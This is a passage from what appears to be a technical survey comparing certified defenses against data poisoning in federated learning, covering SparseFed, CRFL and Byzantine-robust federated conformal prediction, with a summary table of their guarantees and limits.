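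### Certificates that do not promise a label

A "certified" defense does not always guarantee a predicted label. In *SparseFed* (2022), Panda and colleagues limit poisoning by applying only the largest entries of the combined update. Their certified radius appears to limit the distance between the poisoned and attack-free parameters. In CRFL, the certified radius is instead how much the training data can change without changing the predicted label. A limit on parameters guarantees a label only with a margin condition or a noisy vote.

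Conformal prediction offers another kind of guarantee. Instead of one label, it returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Clients run the trained model on held-out examples and score how poorly its probabilities fit the correct labels. The server uses these scores to set a threshold, and the set for a new input contains every label whose score is below it. By reporting false scores, malicious clients can make the sets too small to be reliable or too large to be useful.

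Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024) protect this last step in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*. Each client summarises its scores in a histogram. The server measures how far each histogram is from its nearest neighbours, much as Krum does with updates, and discards the most distant ones. The theorem shows that the rate stays close to its target if honest clients outnumber malicious ones. Part of the remaining error depends on how much honest histograms differ. With ten equal clients, two of them malicious, and honest histograms whose entries differ by at most 0.1 in total, this part is about 3.3 percentage points. Limited data adds further error, which shrinks as honest clients contribute more examples.

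This guarantee is an average over inputs. If the rate is 90%, the sets for 100 out of 1,000 X-rays may leave out the correct diagnosis, and all 100 may belong to patients with the same rare disease. A backdoor that affects one input in a thousand would hardly change the rate. Kang and colleagues also take the trained model as given, so their theorem does not compare the model's labels with those of a model trained without an attack. The guarantee is still useful to a hospital that wants a reliable measure of uncertainty across its patients.

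The table compares the methods. "Same label" means the label that the same method would have predicted without the attack.

| Method | What it guarantees | Attackers covered | Models | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRFL | Same label for one input | Clients that make bounded changes to data and attack together in one round | Convex losses; usable constants for logistic regression | Noise lowers accuracy |
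| Client-level privacy | Same label for one input | A few clients that send anything | Any | Honest server, noise and about 1,000 training runs |
| Example-level privacy | Same label for one input | Clients that alter a few examples but follow the protocol | Any | Noise and repeated training |
| Reachable-parameter bounds | Same label for one input | Limited data poisoning in central training | Models trained by gradient steps | Calculated ranges can become too wide |
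| Sampling and noise (Rose and Oprea) | Same label for one input | Limited changes to data in central training | Any | Many models trained on noisy samples |
| SparseFed | Apparently a limit on parameter change | Malicious clients | Federated models | Needs a further step to protect labels |
| Robust conformal prediction | Correct label in the set at a chosen average rate | A minority of clients that send false scores after training | Any trained classifier | Returns a set of labels and allows errors on some inputs |
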